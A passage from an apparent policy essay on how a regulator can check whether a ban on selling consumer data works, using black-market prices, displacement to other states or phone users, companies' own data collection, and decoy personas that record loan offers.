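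Prices can help show a control's effects. After Apple's change, prices for financial data and data from phones rose on criminal markets relative to other goods, as one would expect if supply had shrunk. If the price of banned data rises and few sellers offer it, the control is probably working. If buyers start paying more for legal data about prepaid phones or late-night browsing, they may have found a substitute. A single price isn't enough to tell, because higher demand also raises prices.

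Sellers may also switch to people the control doesn't cover. If they switched from Delaware to Pennsylvania, harm would fall in one state and rise in the other, and comparing the two would exaggerate the benefit. Bian and colleagues looked for a similar shift from iPhone users to Android users. They found the largest effect in ZIP codes where iPhones dominated. If thieves had simply switched targets within a ZIP code, the effect should have been largest where there were many Android users to switch to. Delaware could check for a shift to Pennsylvania by also tracking a more distant state, where sellers would have less reason to go.

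A company could also replace purchased data with data it collects itself. Warning signs include ad budgets moving to large platforms, more loan ads in chatbots, and new websites that offer advice about bills and ask visitors for their details. Lead generators might add consent boxes so that they can describe a sale as something the applicant requested.

Decoys can reveal these changes without anyone having to predict the route. The regulator can create pairs of invented people who differ only in whether they seem short of money, have them fill in forms, browse and talk to chatbots, and record every offer they get. If the decoys who seem short of money stop getting calls but start seeing ads for the same expensive loan, the lender has found another way to reach people like Becky.
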